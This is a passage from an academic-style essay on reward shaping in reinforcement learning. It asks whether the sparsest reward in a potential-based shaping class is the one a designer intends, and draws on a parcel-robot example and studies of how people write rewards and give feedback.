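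## The argument that the sparsest reward is the intended one

An engineer who changes the discount factor, or who attaches a reward to actions and then changes the dynamics, has to choose one member of the shaping class. Choosing the sparsest makes sense only if it is the intended one, and "intended" has at least four meanings. The intended reward could be the one that:

- the designer wrote
- expresses what the designer values for its own sake
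- should carry over to new conditions
- the designer would accept as an explanation of the agent's behavior

### One task, four intended rewards

Suppose a robot carries parcels down the corridor, with γ = 0.9. The designer wants parcels to arrive and values each arrival at 9. The robot learns slowly from that reward alone, so the designer adds a potential of 6, 7, 8 and 9 in cells 0 to 3 and puts the shaped reward in the code.

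The robot's next building has a different layout, and its software doesn't discount. A bonus of 9 would make every route there equally good, regardless of length. A cost of 1 per move sends the robot along the shortest route. Later, a customer asks why a parcel was late. The designer thinks the clearest answer is a list of penalties for wasted moves, such as 1.71 for moving left from cell 3.

| Meaning of "intended" | Reward | Nonzero transitions (of 8) |
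|---|---|---|
| What the designer wrote | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for moving right, −0.6 to −1.8 for the wall and moving left | 7 |
| What the designer values | 9 for arriving | 1 |
| What should carry over | −1 for every move | 8 |
| What explains the behavior | Penalties for hitting the wall or moving left | 4 |

All four rewards belong to the same shaping class at γ = 0.9. The sparsest, the bonus, is the one that matches what this designer values. But a designer who cared only about delay would value −1 per move, and the bonus would still be the sparsest reward.

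### The argument and its Bayesian form

The case for sparsity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One member of the class is the intended reward.
2. Designers tend to state what they want on few transitions.
3. Shaping and learning add nonzero rewards and rarely remove them.
4. So the sparsest member is probably the intended one.

Bayes' rule shows how much depends on the premises about designers. For two rewards R₁ and R₂,

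P(R₁ | behavior) / P(R₂ | behavior) = [P(behavior | R₁) / P(behavior | R₂)] × [P(R₁) / P(R₂)].

If both rewards are in the same class and the agent has finished learning, they predict the same behavior, so the first ratio on the right is 1. The odds after watching the agent therefore equal the prior odds, however long one watches.

"Sparse rewards are more likely" does not specify a prior. If each additional nonzero transition makes a reward ten times less likely, the corridor's goal reward of 1 is 1,000 times as likely as the advantage-like reward, because it has one nonzero transition instead of four. If the prior instead falls exponentially with the total size of the reward, the advantage-like reward is about 1.5 times as likely as the goal reward, because its total is 0.588 instead of 1.

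Someone who can read the code has more evidence than the behavior alone. Suppose the code gives −1 for every move. Either the designer meant that penalty, or the designer meant a bonus of 9 and added a potential of 10 in every cell. Suppose, for illustration, that half of designers leave their reward unshaped and one in a hundred would add exactly that potential. The code is then 50 times as likely if the designer meant the penalty, so the bonus is the better guess only if designers mean it more than 50 times as often as the penalty. Any rule that uses only the equivalence class to choose a reward ignores this evidence.

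### Whether there is a single intended reward

If the dynamics and discount factor stay fixed and training runs to the end, every reward in the class leads to the same actions. Asking which one the designer meant could then be like asking whether a surveyor meant heights above sea level or above the town square, since the zero point is a convention that doesn't affect the differences between heights.

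One reply is that people do distinguish what they want from how they get it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the difference matters once there are new options, because an assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

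The designer, unlike the agent, can also choose whether to start an episode at all. Shaping changes the return from a starting state by −Φ(s₀), so whether a run is worth starting can depend on which member of the class is used. A perfect delivery from cell 0 is worth 6.56 with the bonus of 9 but −3.44 with a cost of 1 per move, so someone who minded only delay would prefer that nobody ordered the parcel. The advantage-like reward makes every perfect run worth zero. A designer who would pay to have the parcel delivered therefore has a preference that rules out some members of the class, even though the robot's behavior is consistent with all of them.

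This supports the premise for what the designer values, although some designers may never have considered the question. Only the written reward is always a single, definite function. The reward that should carry over can depend on the planned change, so there may be several. There may also be several acceptable explanations, which is why Jenner and Gleave suggest letting the user choose among simplified rewards.

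### How people write rewards

Advice on reward design supports the premise that designers care about what happens on only a few transitions. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) quote Sutton and Barto's rule in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward should communicate what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. They add that a reward matching the true measure of success is often sparse, such as 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

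They also found that experts rarely write such rewards. Of 24 experts they surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. In a separate study, 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning each had an hour to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

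Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from it. But 97% of participants shaped the reward, trying about four versions each. 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy scored worse than the optimum in at least some layouts. One of these rewards gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither, so its best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever.

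Most participants (83%) said they chose reward values by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. The study covers one gridworld, and most participants were students. But the participants knew the true score and still wrote a different reward, so the study is good evidence that the reward people write in code is usually not the sparsest one. It doesn't show what people value when nobody gives them a score.

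Driving is a better case for that question. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications that trained driving agents. They judged that 13 used shaped rewards, for example by rewarding the car for staying near the center of its lane or penalizing it for changing lanes, and that two more arguably did. They studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of the eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

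This kind of shaping can change the best policy. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison, seven scored the car that crashes higher. The sparsest equivalent of any of those seven would also score it higher.

Their list of what a driving reward should measure includes progress, time, collisions, fuel, wear and the passengers' experience. Collisions are rare, but a car uses fuel and time on nearly every step, so a driving reward that measured only outcomes, with no shaping, would still be dense. The advice to reward outcomes leads to a sparse reward only when the outcomes are rare.

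### Rewards written by language models

Researchers who ask language models to write rewards usually have a separate measure of success. *RDA* (2026) compares its generated rewards with a baseline that gives 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. It also compares them with the benchmark developers' rewards, which combine terms for distance, balance and other aspects of the task. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), the "sparse" rewards are the fitness measures the researchers use to judge all the others.

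In these benchmarks, the people who defined the task often expressed what they wanted as a reward on only a few transitions, and the dense reward came later as a training aid. But *RF-Agent* (2026) lists movement speed alongside success rate as a performance measure, and a running robot has a speed on every step. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* also includes locomotion tasks with dense rewards among its 13 environments.

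Rewards for training language models look even sparser. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes the typical reward for a checkable task as a single 0 or 1 for the whole response. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that these rewards are often sparse because the system assigns them only at the end of a response. But a reward model's single score may combine accuracy, tone and safety, so the designer could care about every sentence even when only the last step has a reward.

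The dense substitutes are also a problem for the idea that training rewards are shaped copies of sparse ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another, to give feedback on near misses. Shaping adds the same amount to every complete response, so a reward that scores a complete but wrong response higher for being close is not a shaped copy of the original.

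### How people give feedback

The premise that learning adds nonzero rewards also depends on what people's feedback means. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the same passable route, and the researchers compared the feedback people gave to its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

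The average feedback on the step was 9.8 after bad behavior, −18.3 after passable behavior and −10.8 after good behavior. People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise, so no fixed reward function can describe their feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of an action over the learner's current policy, and *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) uses the same model.

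In the corridor, this model partly supports the premise. A trainer's feedback would match the goal reward while the agent always moves left, and the advantage-like reward once it always moves right. Minimizing the count over all eight transitions recovers the goal reward from this later feedback. But minimizing it over a sample of the trained agent's behavior would not recover the goal reward, because the sample contains none of the moves that earn penalties.

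Another problem is that averaging feedback from the whole of training can produce a reward outside the class. A learner makes different moves at different stages, so the average for each transition reflects a different mixture of potentials. If the trainer had judged every transition equally often at every stage, the average would be in the class, and its potential would be the average of the potentials.

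Real feedback can be further from a shaped reward than the advantage model suggests. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had 39 people judge single steps by virtual dogs that were supposed to follow a path to a house and keep out of the garden. Feedback ranged from −1 (a mild shock) to 1 (a few treats). With the feedback from 36 of the participants, a dog could collect a net reward by walking in a loop back to where it started. On one six-step loop through the garden, the average total was +1.20.

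The researchers conclude that people use praise to signal that an action was correct and don't expect the learner to maximize it. One large group praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the experiment, found only one participant whose feedback suited a learner that maximizes reward. The researchers also had 37 people each train one dog over eight simulated days. Many gradually reduced their praise, but the feedback 24 of them gave for the loop still had a positive total on the last day.

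Without discounting, potential shaping cannot change the total reward of a loop. If someone treats this feedback as a reward function, every member of its equivalence class, including the sparsest, makes circling forever better than entering the house. The people wanted the dog to go home, so the intended reward isn't in the class.

Learning a reward from people's choices can have a similar result. Marklund and colleagues consider people who judge a short clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. Suppose a standard method assumes that people judge only by the rewards, and it compares single steps from the same starting state. They prove that, given unlimited data connecting all the states, the method learns the value function plus a constant and treats it as a reward. This differs from shaping by the value function, which also subtracts the value of the state the agent leaves.

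Their example has three states. An agent waits in a common state, passes through a state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward and then returns to the common state. If the wait lasts 98 steps on average and the goal's reward is 20, completing the cycle earns 19 every 100 steps, or 0.19 per step. If the learned reward gives the middle state 1 instead of −1, the cycle appears to earn 0.21 per step, while staying in the middle state appears to earn 1. The agent therefore stays there and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

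### From sparse to sparsest

Even if designers usually care about few transitions, the sparsest reward in a class may not be the one they intend. A rule that uses only the class picks the same reward for every designer whose reward belongs to it, so its accuracy within the class is the share of those designers who intended that reward. If 70% of the designers whose rewards fall in the parcel robot's class value arrivals and 30% mind delay, choosing the arrival bonus is right 70% of the time. The two cart-pole designers show that such disagreements occur in practice.

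Ties for sparsest lower this ceiling. In the ten-cell corridor with an undiscounted step cost, 512 rewards tie, so someone who was certain that the designer meant one of them but had no other information would have a 1 in 512 chance of picking the right one.

Shaping can also remove nonzero rewards by moving them to a bottleneck, as it did at the door of the room. For example, suppose a language model is solving a math problem, rewards are not discounted, and a checker gives 1 for a response that ends with the correct answer. After the model writes the decisive line, there are 1,000 ways to finish. Of these, 990 keep the correct answer and 10 change it to a wrong one, so the checker's reward is nonzero on 990 final steps.

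If every unfinished text after the decisive line has a potential of 1, writing that line earns 1, finishing correctly earns 1 − 1 = 0, and finishing with a wrong answer earns −1. Only 11 transitions then have nonzero rewards, so minimizing their number favors a reward for writing the decisive line and a penalty for retracting it. The person who wrote the checker wanted correct final answers, and a reward for those was already very sparse compared with scoring every token.

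### Training rewards and evaluation standards

A defender of sparsity can accept that designers write dense rewards but argue that sparsity recovers the standard by which they judge the result. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) separates such a standard from the reward. In its framework, a fitness function evaluates an agent's whole history, while the agent learns from a reward function that may be quite different. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness for a particular kind of learner in a range of environments.

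They tested this in an earlier version of the food-and-water grid. Fitness rose by 1 on every step the agent was not hungry, and thirst had no direct effect on it. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each with a value for every combination of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn for 75,000 steps. The best function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. It penalized thirst in a hungry agent, as did every other function that beat the best one based on hunger alone.

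This supports the distinction between a sparse standard and a dense training reward, but it undermines the claim that minimizing the count recovers the standard from the training reward. The fitness reward and the best training reward both depend only on the state, so in this grid they could share a shaping class only if they differed by a constant. The best training reward also depends on thirst, so no potential can turn it into the fitness reward.

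The details of a training reward may also reflect the learner more than the goal. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards in their version of the grid. The rewards' performance rankings at discount factors (γ) of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent an average of about 94,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8, but about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. A designer who tunes a reward by trial and error therefore adds features that suit one algorithm, and these need not take the form of a potential.

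Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence about the designer's goal rather than an exact statement of it. This method can include goals outside the shaping class and use what researchers know about how designers make mistakes, and its prior could include sparsity.

If the designer did use potential-based shaping, the evaluation standard is still in the class, and choosing the sparsest reward may recover it. But Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the true reward and the shaping separately and to report returns under both. Designers who do this don't need to infer the standard later.

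### When the argument works

The argument is sound for a reward that expresses what the designer values if four conditions hold:

- The designer is much more likely to value rare events, such as arrivals, than quantities that build up on every step, such as delay or fuel.
- The available reward differs from the intended one only by potential-based shaping at a known discount factor. Hand-tuned bonuses and raw human feedback usually fail this condition.
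- The intended reward has fewer nonzero transitions than any other member of the class. This excludes ties and bottlenecks that shaping can exploit.
- The search counts nonzero rewards over all possible transitions. If it minimizes total size instead, the intended reward must also have the smallest total.

The parcel robot can meet all four. Its designer started with a bonus of 9 and added a potential, which produced the seven nonzero rewards in the code. The original bonus is the only member of the class with just one nonzero reward, so minimizing the number of nonzero rewards recovers it. Minimizing total size would instead return the penalties for wasted moves.

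Only the third condition follows from the task and the candidate reward alone. The others require knowing how the designer produced the reward and what designers of similar tasks usually want. If that is unclear, asking whether the designer would prefer a prompt delivery to no order at all can distinguish a bonus from a penalty per move.
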